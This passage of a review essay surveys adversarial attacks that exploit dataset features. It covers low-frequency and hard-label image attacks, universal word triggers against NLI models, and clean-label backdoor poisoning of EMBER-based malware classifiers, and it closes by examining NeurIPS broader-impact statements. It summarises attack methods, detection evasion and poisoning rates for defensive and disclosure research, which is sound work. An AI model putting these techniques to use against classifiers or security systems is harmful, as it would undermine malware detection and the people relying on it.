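The low-frequency attack also worked better against two defences that compress an image or reduce its number of colour levels before classifying it. Such processing tends to remove fine-grained perturbations. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence. After 30,000 queries, the low-frequency version had, on average, reached the researchers' target for a barely visible change, without using any knowledge of which defence it faced.

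Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. In their example, the attack changed a photograph's top label from "dog breed" to "close-up", and the perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The ordinary attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries. This shows that the method can work on a commercial system whose training data the attacker does not know, but the researchers do not report how often it succeeds.

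### A smaller space or the right one

These results do not show whether low frequencies are special or whether any smaller search space would have helped. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two explanations by comparing perturbations limited to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of DCT patterns each time (18.3 per cent of the total in one setting). They tested the perturbations on 1,000 images, against one normally trained network and the best defences from a 2017 competition.

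The low-frequency perturbations always did better than the other three kinds. The attacker therefore benefits from searching the right subspace, as the geometry predicts, and not just a smaller one.

Sharma and colleagues also found limits to the benefit. The low-frequency attack clearly outperformed an attack that could use all frequencies only against defended networks, and it did worse against the normally trained network. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks needed fewer queries on undefended networks, because the two teams gave the attacker different information. Sharma and colleagues calculated gradients, either on the attacked network or on another network from which they transferred the perturbations. Restricting the frequencies mostly removes options for an attacker whose gradients already show how to change the image, whereas a black-box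 attacker has to use queries to get that information.

The effect was large against the defended networks. The competition's winning entry cleaned each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Attacks using low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the cleaning step as without it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences had relied on perturbations being fine-grained.

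Restricting perturbations to low frequencies also makes them easier to see. At the competition's limit, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, people could see the low-frequency perturbations but not perturbations of the same size without the frequency restriction. Counting only successes within a numerical limit therefore overstates the advantage if the attacker also needs to avoid human notice.

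The gains did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to its tiny images, which have too narrow a range of frequencies. The 2020 measurements showed similar margins across frequencies on CIFAR-10, which suggests a related reason, that a low-frequency search leaves out many directions that would have worked. An attacker who applied the ImageNet rule to CIFAR-10 without checking would lose much of its benefit.

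### Knowledge of the dataset, the image and the model

The low-frequency attacks use knowledge about a whole kind of data, which applies to many networks. Guo and colleagues reasoned from a general property of photographs, and the margin measurements later supported this for ImageNet. An attacker can also use knowledge about the single image under attack, which is easy to get because the attacker already has the image. Knowledge about the model is harder to get, because the attacker has to query the model or study a similar one. Two attacks from 2026 show how much these other kinds of knowledge can help.

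*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which uses only the image being attacked and the model's predicted label. DPAttack calculates how much each frequency varies across small blocks of the image and chooses a starting direction in which the more variable frequencies are stronger. This takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary was on average 0.078 of the pixel range away along this direction, compared with 0.354 along the starting direction of ADBA, which shifts every pixel the same way. ADBA was the strongest earlier attack in most of the paper's comparisons.

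The better starting direction leans more towards $u$. Liu and colleagues proved that this holds on average if the frequencies that vary most in an image are also the ones to which the model is sensitive, and if their simplified model of the gradient is accurate enough. Their evidence that the frequencies match in this way is mixed. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, the correlation was 0.81 in the brightness channel. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, and they found that the models were much more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

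DPAttack nevertheless needed far fewer queries than ADBA on ResNet-50. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each attack succeeded within a fixed number of queries, with each pixel changed by at most 5 per cent of its range.

| Query budget | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

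The advantage is large when an attacker can send only a few dozen queries and almost disappears at a thousand. These figures are for the version that chooses its block size during the attack, which takes about 15 queries per image. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37 per cent of images within 10 queries, but the researchers had picked the size that worked best across their tests.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same limit on the change to each pixel. DPAttack succeeded on 75 to 100 per cent of the images, with an average of about 20 queries per success, while ADBA succeeded on 33 to 83 per cent. On Google's service, DPAttack succeeded on 100 per cent and ADBA on 53 per cent. The 20 queries are not directly comparable with the 1,000 that Guo and colleagues used on Google's service in 2018, because the 2026 limit permits an average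 squared change up to 2.5 times as large and the service may have changed since then.

The image statistics alone do not explain the improvement. The researchers tested different starting directions with ADBA's search method, at a budget of 500 queries. Against the vision transformer, the frequency-based start and ADBA's own start both succeeded on 75.5 per cent of images. Success rose to 85.5 per cent only when the frequency-based start was combined with a new search method, which keeps together neighbouring pixels that the start has shifted in the same direction. Against an adversarially trained network, the frequency-based start lowered success from 45.0 to 28.5 per cent with the old search and raised it slightly, to 47.0 per cent, with the new one. The start might matter more at budgets below 500 queries, which this test did not cover.

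Adversarial training reduced DPAttack's advantage in the main comparison as well. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a budget of 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5 per cent of images and ADBA on 45.0 per cent. Although DPAttack needs few queries, Blacklight, a defence that checks for series of similar queries, detected 76.5 per cent of the attacks within 100 queries. The researchers had to modify the attack to avoid detection altogether.

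### Learning the subspace from another model

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used knowledge of the target model, which they obtained from a stand-in model. They started from the observation that adversarial perturbations are low-rank, meaning that a few directions are enough to describe them. Part of their argument is mathematical. Close to a given image, a network with $C$ classes behaves roughly like $C$ linear functions, and the smallest perturbation is a combination of their weights, so it lies in a space of at most $C$ dimensions. For ImageNet, that means 1,000 dimensions instead of 150,528.

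This proof alone does not give the attacker a subspace to search, because the linear functions differ from image to image. An attacker needs directions that work for many images and for a model whose gradients they cannot see. The evidence that such directions exist is experimental. The researchers calculated gradients on a freely available network, using 9,000 images outside the attack targets, and trained a second network to compress those gradients. They then modified existing black-box attacks so that the random directions were drawn from the compressed space.

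The largest reduction in queries came on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The researchers attacked 100 images and counted an attack as successful if the perturbation was no longer than 2. HopSkipJump, an established attack that uses only the predicted label, needed about 10,000 queries per image to succeed on 34 per cent of them, but fewer than 1,000 with the learned space. After both versions had used all their queries, the median perturbation was 2.64 without the learned space and 0.82 with it.

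The birds were an unusually favourable case. For photographs of cars, the median perturbation fell only from 2.94 to 2.51, and for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet it fell from 1.63 to 1.07. The researchers suggest that a network trained only to tell birds apart relies on a narrower set of features, which leaves fewer directions to search. If this is right, knowing the features of a specialised dataset may help an attacker more than knowing those of a general one.

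When the researchers instead reduced the same gradients with principal component analysis, a simpler, standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation, the attack did only about as well as it did with no restriction. This supports Sharma and colleagues' finding for frequencies that a smaller space is not enough by itself. The learned space is not a flat subspace like the one in the formula, so the geometry explains the efficiency gain only approximately.

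The attacker did not need to know the target's dataset. In one test, the researchers attacked a bird classifier that was not trained on ImageNet. The median perturbation was 1.81 without the learned space, 0.58 when they learned the space from ImageNet pictures, and 0.75 when they learned it from photographs of celebrities' faces. Adding more bird pictures to the ImageNet sample improved the attack further. Data similar to the target's therefore helped, but the attacker got most of the benefit without it. A sample of 1,000 pictures was enough to reach a median of 0.72.

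Query counts don't include the work of preparing such an attack. The attacker has to find a reference model, collect pictures and train the compressing network. These steps require no queries and don't alert the target's owner. The preparation is most worthwhile for someone who plans to attack many images, because the same learned space works for all of them. DPAttack needs no such preparation, but it must analyse each image separately.

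### What a map of the features would add

None of these attacks took its search directions from margin measurements like those of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. The DPAttack researchers came closest to testing how much such measurements help an attack. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured how strongly noise in each frequency band affected several models, then aimed the attack at the bands where one model was most sensitive. This worked only marginally better than using the image's own statistics when they attacked that same model, and much worse when they attacked a different one.

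For ordinary photographs, a detailed map of one model's sensitive frequencies seems to add little to what an attacker can calculate from the image. Knowing which features networks learn from a dataset could be more useful when those features are faint in the images. This may be true of CIFAR-10, because photographs usually vary little at the high frequencies that networks trained on it also use. An attacker guided by image statistics would tend to overlook those frequencies unless they had read the 2020 analysis. How many queries this would save is unknown, since none of the four attack studies measured it.

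## The same risk in text and malware datasets

Text allows a more direct test of how much a published list of features helps an attacker, because a feature can be a single word that anyone can copy from a paper, whereas a feature in an image may be a faint pattern that the attacker has to work out how to reproduce. Malware classifiers fall somewhere in between, since many of their features have plain names, such as file size, but an attacker cannot change all of them without breaking the program.

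### Words that give away the label

In natural language inference, a classifier is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) of 2015 is a standard dataset for this task. Paid online workers read photo captions, which served as the premises, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

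Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis in each pair. It chose the right label for 67.0 per cent of the SNLI test pairs, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 per cent. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent on the two test sets, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label. The researchers call the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts. These patterns help predict the label but come from the way people wrote the data, not from the task itself.

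To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

The value is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and rises as they occur together more often than chance would predict. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examines part of SNLI, in which 93 per cent of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, the share would be about a third.

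Many of the artifacts seem to come from shortcuts that helped the workers write quickly. The workers often contradicted a caption by adding a negation or by claiming that the people in it were asleep. For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral sentences they added a purpose or an adjective. The instructions may have encouraged these shortcuts through their sample answers for the caption about the two dogs, which were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

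No single word accounts for the result. Each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI appears in only 0.1 to 3.2 per cent of the contradictions. Sentence length also helps predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral.

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to show that researchers had overestimated their models, and they did not propose an attack. One leading model, ESIM, scored 92.6 per cent on the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right but 71.3 per cent on the others. However, someone who wants to fool such a model could use the same list of words to choose what to add to a sentence.

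### From a word list to an attack

Within a few months, *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) used a cue of this kind to test models. It added "and false is not true" to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses, which inserts a strong negation word without changing the meaning. Three people labelled a set of the altered pairs to check whether the odd phrasing also confused human readers.

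The best-known attack on SNLI models did not start from a word list. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers, short sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. They searched for the trigger $t$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)\right)\right],$$

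where $x$ is an input text, $f(t; x)$ is the model's output when the trigger precedes that text, $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from that answer. The search starts with a neutral word such as "the". It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement would help most across a batch of examples, makes the replacement and repeats the process. The attacker needs white-box access only during the search. Afterwards, anyone can use the trigger without any access to the model's internals.

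For SNLI, the trigger was a single word added before the hypothesis. The researchers used two models in the search and kept a third for testing. On entailment pairs, the five best words reduced the average accuracy of the three models from 89.94 to 0.64 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 0.55). The third model lost the most accuracy. With "nobody" added, one model labelled 99.43 per cent of the entailment pairs as contradictions. A human reader might also take "nobody" as a real negation, but negation cannot explain why "championship" reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.06 per cent.

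Wallace and colleagues found the triggers first and then compared them with the known artifacts. They ranked all the words in SNLI by PMI and looked up ten triggers for each label. All ten triggers for contradiction were among the top 3 per cent of words, as were eight of the ten for neutral. For entailment, only five of the ten were in the top 5 per cent.

The triggers also mostly failed to push models towards entailment. On contradiction pairs, the best words reduced accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. Gururangan and colleagues had found that 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of other hypotheses. A fixed trigger cannot exploit this pattern because it would have to match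 a different premise each time.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the list of artifacts would have been enough for an attack without the gradient search. They put high-PMI contradiction words in front of entailment hypotheses, and the accuracy of one of their models fell to 1.45 per cent with "tv", 2.26 per cent with "no" and 3.77 per cent with "naked". The five words from the gradient search had reduced it to between 0.06 and 1.07 per cent. All three artifact words appear in the 2018 paper, so its readers could have carried out an attack almost as strong without gradients and with hardly any queries. The test covered only one model and one kind of error, but it comes much closer to directly measuring the attacker's benefit than anything in the image studies.

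The same approach worked poorly on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short paragraphs. The attacker chooses a false answer in advance, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and adds it to the paragraph with a few words around it. Wallace and colleagues built 20 triggers for each type of question from words that often appear next to correct answers. The table shows how often the best of them made the attacked model give exactly the false answer.

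| Question | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With words from the gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

Except on "who" questions, adding the word list to the false answer made the attack little or no more successful. The SQuAD models seem to have relied on a more general shortcut, choosing a phrase that looked like the right type of answer. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, such as "when?", the gradient-based triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0 per cent of the time for "why". The attack revealed this shortcut, whereas researchers had published the SNLI weakness before the attack on it.

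These figures come from small, single-task networks that predate today's large language models.

### EMBER and the reasons for releasing it

Before 2018, malware detection researchers had no large public dataset comparable to ImageNet. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes several obstacles. Copyright often prevents people from sharing harmless programs, an expert takes much longer to label a file than a photograph, and a large collection of working malware could endanger people who don't know how to handle it.

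Endgame, the security company where Anderson and Roth worked, released descriptions of the files in EMBER instead of the files themselves. The dataset covers 1.1 million Windows programs. For each one, it lists readable properties such as the file size, the system functions it uses and the number of web addresses it contains. It also includes a digital fingerprint that lets researchers with access to the original file identify it. The release also included code that turns each program's properties into 2,351 numbers, as well as a trained classifier that detected about 93 per cent of the malware while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless files. Anderson and Roth called the dataset relatively easy, since more than 40 antivirus products had already flagged each malicious file.

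Research on attacks was one of EMBER's intended uses from the start. Endgame defended this about a year later in a blog post, *Why we release our security research*, published the week after OpenAI decided not to release its full GPT-2 language model. (Elastic has since taken over Endgame and its blog.) The post concedes that EMBER could be misused and that the "source code" of a modern malware classifier can help an attacker. It still gives priority to educating researchers and defenders, and argues that defenders can reduce a risk better once someone has shown them the weakness.

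The post also discusses an earlier Endgame tool that altered malware until a classifier missed it. The company argued that using the tool in a real attack would take a lot of work and that attackers had much easier and cheaper options. Sophos (2020) made a similar case for its collection of 20 million samples, which included disarmed malware. This argument about marginal risk is plausible for criminals who can already buy or copy working malware. But Endgame's post gives no cost figures for either route, so a reader can't check the comparison.

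EMBER became a standard benchmark. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats and includes malware that antivirus products initially missed. Researchers still use the original. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) calls EMBER a widely used benchmark and a standard definition of features, and uses a classifier trained on its 2018 version.

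### Using feature importance to poison the training data

The attacks described so far change an input after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data instead. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied a form of poisoning that creates a backdoor in the classifier. The attacker puts a pattern into harmless files likely to end up in the training data, and the classifier learns to associate that pattern with harmless software. The attacker later puts the same pattern into malware so that the classifier lets it through.

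Security companies often train on files that the public uploads to shared platforms, where existing antivirus products provide the labels. An attacker can therefore contribute files but cannot choose their labels. The attack does not require control over the labels because the poisoned files are harmless and correctly labeled.

The researchers chose the pattern using SHAP, a standard method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP divides the model's output for a file into a contribution from each feature, which is positive if the feature points to malware and negative if it points to harmless software. Adding up these contributions over many files shows which features influence the model most. One version of the attack used the most influential features, and a stealthier version used combinations of properties that already occurred together in many harmless programs.

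The main experiments used EMBER. An attacker who could set any feature needed to poison 6,000 of the 600,000 training files, or 1 per cent, and alter only 8 of the 2,351 features. The retrained classifier caught less than 3 per cent of the malware carrying the pattern, although a classifier trained on clean data had caught all of it. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so the company would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

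Real files restrict the attacker much more. Most of EMBER's 2,351 numbers combine many properties through a hash function that is hard to reverse, and others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues could reliably control only 17. When they limited the attack to these, still at 1 per cent poisoning, the classifier caught 55.8 per cent of the marked malware under the strongest version of the attack and 83.2 per cent under the stealthiest. When they ran the altered files in an isolated environment, the harmless ones kept their label, but only 61 to 66 per cent of the malware remained malicious.

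The researchers tested three ways of cleaning the training data. The most successful, which looks for unusual files, removed all 6,000 poisoned files in the less stealthy attacks and restored detection to above 99 per cent, but it also discarded between 11,000 and 16,000 harmless files. Against the stealthiest version of the attack, it found at most 204 of the 6,000. The other two methods found no more than 1,610, and the one that found the most also discarded over 115,000 harmless files.

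Feature importance analysis was also essential to the successful defence, and the attacker had used the same kind of analysis to choose where to hide the pattern. The defence worked only when applied to the 32 most important features. When applied to all of EMBER's features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files.

A published list of important features would probably help this attacker less than the SNLI word list helps someone attacking a text model, because an attacker with only a fifth of the training data could calculate the importance scores and do almost as well as one with all of it. The attacker does need to know which features the victim's classifier uses, which Severi and colleagues name as a limitation. Publishing the dataset and its feature format therefore helps the attacker more than publishing an analysis of them, at least against companies that use a similar format.

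Later studies have looked at other parts of the attack. *RAMP* (2026) examines which harmless files to poison, and *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines which values to give the chosen features. The success of such an attack therefore depends on more than knowing which features are important.

### Readability, real adversaries and remedies

A readable feature reduces the skill an attacker needs, but it also makes the attack easier to notice. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can catch ungrammatical triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which Wallace and colleagues used against a film review classifier. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) addressed this weakness with triggers that read more naturally. In malware, a feature may have a clear name and still be difficult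 to change. Low-frequency patterns in images, by contrast, mean little to a person but are easy to change, because an attacker can freely alter every pixel.

Malware offers the strongest case for a real adversary, because malware writers have to get past antivirus software to make money. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, records that someone uploaded many mutated versions of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a platform that supplies files and labels to security companies. Some versions could not run, but the platform still classified them as the same ransomware family. The AVID entry does not connect the uploads to any analysis of features. SNLI, by contrast, is a research benchmark, and an attacker gains nothing by fooling a model trained on it. Wallace and colleagues name other text systems as possible targets, such as fake news detectors, but these use other data and may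 have other artifacts. For images, the phishing pages in NIST's example show that real attackers exist, but those attackers used crude edits.

Removing the feature from the data looks most promising for text, because an annotation artifact is an accident of how people wrote the sentences, but even there it is difficult. Gururangan and colleagues note that if a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will remain mostly in neutral and entailment sentences and become a cue for those labels. Deleting all the easy examples would also remove real knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the cues across the labels or changing the workers' instructions.

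Replacing the workers with language models made the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4 and two smaller models. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses reached 86 to 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for the same type of classifier on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses also scored 88 per cent on those from GPT-4, so an attacker's knowledge of the old artifacts might remain useful after developers replace the dataset.

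*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports a better result. Without the premise, two language models scored between 21 and 29 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall, below the paper's 33.3 per cent baseline for guessing. This suggests that careful design can avoid the most obvious cues. But a model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing could also score below 33.3 per cent, so the result does not rule out artifacts that a classifier trained on the hypotheses would find.

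In malware datasets, the influential features are often real evidence of what a program does. Removing them would weaken detection, and an attacker could build the pattern from other features. Removing suspicious files or relying more on trusted sources makes more sense, though trusted collections are small. Images involve a similar trade-off. The network trained on CIFAR-10 without its fine patterns was harder to fool with high-frequency perturbations but less accurate.

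## Stating negative implications in a paper

When developers cannot easily remove the features that attackers exploit, authors can at least warn readers about them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave this warning in a "Broader impact" section, which NeurIPS required in every paper it accepted in 2020. The value of such a warning depends on what the conference asked for and how carefully authors thought about their answers.

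### The 2020 requirement

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) traces the rule to a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who wanted peer review to cover the harms of research as well as its benefits. The four programme chairs of NeurIPS 2020, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, introduced the rule. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) quotes their reasoning that machine learning had become so pervasive that researchers should also consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure".

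The call for papers asked authors to discuss the potential broader impact of their work, both positive and negative, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. This discussion did not count towards the page limit. Authors who foresaw no particular application, for example because their work was very theoretical, could write that the discussion was not applicable.

The conference was less clear about what would happen to a paper with a poor statement. In its FAQ, it promised not to reject a paper solely because of the statement, but in the call for papers it warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Reviewers could also flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers. Nanayakkara and colleagues think it plausible that the statements influenced some of these flags, but the conference published little about rejections for ethical reasons. About 9 per cent of submissions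 had no statement, although every accepted paper had to include one in its final version.

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers online, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. More than three quarters of the submitters believed that the statements played no part in the decision, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. These shares may not hold for authors in general, because the sample was small compared with the conference's more than 9,000 submissions and respondents chose whether to take part.

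### The warning in the 2020 paper

Most of the roughly 280-word statement by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describes the method and a possible benefit. Networks sometimes use fine patterns that people cannot see, so the researchers suggest using their findings to make networks respond to images more as people do. This could make a network's decisions easier to explain in fields such as medical imaging.

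Two sentences, about a quarter of the text, deal with harm. In the first, the researchers warn that attackers could exploit the datasets' features. In the second, they ask practitioners to be aware of the "low margin blindspots" in their classifiers and to do their best to protect them, especially in safety-critical applications.

In their warning, the researchers specify what an attacker would use, but not who the attacker might be, which systems are at risk or how likely an attack is. They also do not consider whether releasing their code adds to the risk.

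Practitioners would find the advice hard to follow. The blind spots are the small-margin directions. The network relies on features in those directions, so a developer cannot make it ignore them without losing useful information. Adversarial training would offer some protection, but it lowers accuracy on normal images. The statement omits both this option and its drawback, though the paper devotes a section to adversarial training and suggests that its findings could make the procedure faster.

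The paper's conclusion describes the misuse more fully, mentioning the smaller search space and the earlier low-frequency attacks. In it, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list faster black-box attacks among the "important applications that could benefit from our findings", though the statement treats the same outcome as a harm. The two views are compatible, since researchers use attacks to test networks and more efficient attacks make testing more efficient, but the paper does not make this connection. Someone who read only the statement would also not learn that attackers could already look up low-frequency methods, which matters a great deal for how much risk the paper adds.

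None of the four reviewers of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues discussed the statement in their published reviews. One did notice the connection with attacks, listing as a strength that the paper helps explain why low-frequency attacks succeed even against adversarially trained networks. The conference's one-paragraph summary of the reviews describes the paper as particularly relevant to the adversarial example community but does not mention the statement either.

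The reviewers may have answered a question about the statement in a part of the review that the conference kept private. The published reviews have no heading for broader impact, but they also leave out scores that the reviewers refer to. The lack of published comments on the statement therefore does not prove that the reviewers ignored it.

### Two other statements on adversarial robustness

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) remarks on possible harm in a checklist, which NeurIPS introduced in 2021 to replace the compulsory statement. The paper presents a defence in which two networks are trained at the same time. One learns to tell normal images from adversarial ones by the features that a classifier extracts from them, while the classifier learns to extract features that make this impossible but still identify the right class.

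*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) describes an attack that adds recognisable features to a picture instead of faint noise. The researchers adjusted the internal settings of an image generator until it produced patches that made a classifier choose a particular wrong class. The patches also showed people what the classifier had learned. For example, patches that made it mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier's answer changed from a bee, with 55 per cent confidence, to a fly, with 97 per cent confidence.

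The table compares what the three groups wrote in their statements or, in the case of the defence, in the checklist.

| Paper | Who might cause harm | How | How likely | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Malicious users, not described further | Using dataset features to make attacks more efficient | No estimate | Practitioners should know the weak directions and protect them |
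| Bashivan and colleagues | Researchers who study attacks | Developing stronger attacks in response to the defence | "Arguably" the most likely negative outcome, with no estimate | None |
| Casper and colleagues | Malicious users, not described further | Using the method to make a system fail | No estimate | Adversarial training and the diagnosis of flaws |

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the misuse most precisely. Casper and colleagues write only that their work, like any work on attacks, could be used to make a system fail, and then discuss its value for diagnosis. But Casper and colleagues offer better remedies, because they tested them. They show in an appendix that adversarial training helps against their attacks, and they used their method to find wrong associations that a network had learned, including a socially harmful bias.

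The harm that Bashivan and colleagues fear is the least convincing of the three, because stronger attacks also show whether a defence works. In their own results on CIFAR-10, the better version of their defence classified 59.38 per cent of images correctly under a standard white-box attack, compared with 53.3 per cent for TRADES, an established defence. Under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, their defence classified 37.33 per cent correctly and TRADES 43.48 per cent. A developer who had tested only with the first attack might have chosen the weaker defence.

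No group estimated how likely the harm was, although Casper and colleagues had relevant evidence. In their experiments section, they note that people had already pasted images into pornographic pictures to get them past content filters. They also printed ten of their patches and photographed each one next to nine everyday objects. The classifier's average confidence in the attacker's chosen class was 31 per cent, so the attack can work outside a computer. But they acknowledge that an attack with several aims, such as working on any picture while disguising its purpose, takes longer and succeeds less often. They did not include any of this evidence in their brief remark about malicious use.

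Nanayakkara and colleagues draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who defines negligence as failing to foresee and mitigate a risk, and recklessness as going ahead in the face of an unreasonable one. All three groups partly avoid negligence by naming a harm. But they don't estimate how likely or serious the harm would be, and without some idea of both, a reader cannot tell whether it was reasonable to publish.

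### What authors wrote across the conference

The 2020 rule produced nearly 1,900 statements, which researchers soon began to study. Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements in random order and stopped after 300, when further ones added little new. One researcher grouped passages by theme, and all three met periodically to check the groups.

The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 30 per cent of the statements, followed by bias (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21.3 per cent) and privacy (19.3 per cent). Almost two thirds of the statements (64.3 per cent) mentioned who might be affected, often just by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10.3 per cent mentioned when the effects might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate from later effects. About a quarter indicated who should act to reduce harm, while 7.3 per cent made recommendations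 without saying who should carry them out.

By these standards, *Hold me tight!* had a more complete statement than many papers, because it named a misuse and asked a particular group to act. But the statement was mostly positive, with a short caveat near the end, a pattern that Nanayakkara and colleagues found in many statements. They also describe warnings about malicious users as a separate theme.

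Some authors argued that their work added little to what was already possible. Benjamin Biggs and colleagues, who had developed a way of estimating the shape of human bodies from ambiguous images, wrote that they had improved existing methods without introducing a radical new capability, so misuse was unlikely to become easier. This argument about marginal risk could appear in many papers on attacks. It would not have resolved Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' worry about more efficient attacks, because an attack can become much more efficient without gaining any new capability.

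Ashurst and colleagues examined all 1,898 statements that remained after the conference removed one paper from its website. They extracted the text automatically and added information about each paper's subject and its authors' institutions. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138, so the statement by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues was about twice as long as a typical one. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper presenting its language model GPT-3.

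The researchers also counted how many authors had effectively declined to write a statement. They treated every text of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 statements, or 10 per cent, as refusals, although 74 of the short texts were hard to classify. The rate varied widely by subject, from 25 per cent for theory and 24 per cent for optimisation to 2 per cent for applications and 1 per cent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

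To compare the attention given to benefits and harms, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 to "negative", and 1.3 related to "strength" and 0.6 to "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author may mention a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any such word. The result does agree with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements.

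Only a minority of the statements seem to discuss malicious use. The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the collection, so at most 6 per cent of the statements contain it, though authors could have described misuse in other words. "Adversarial" occurs 296 times, but not always as a warning. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that authors generally presented robustness against attacks as a strength of their work and a lack of it as a limitation.

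### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. After reviewing a survey of authors, discussions at a workshop and similar efforts elsewhere, the chairs of the 2021 conference concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They replaced the section with a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility. It includes a question on whether the authors discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and the conference encourages them to give a reason.

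The new format changed authors' incentives. The checklist question covers only bad consequences, whereas the 2020 rule also covered good ones, which made it easy to write mainly about those. But Ashurst and colleagues point out that any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page to compensate, but authors could use it for something else. Ashurst and colleagues also expected that what authors write about harm would become harder to study, because the discussion can appear anywhere in a paper.

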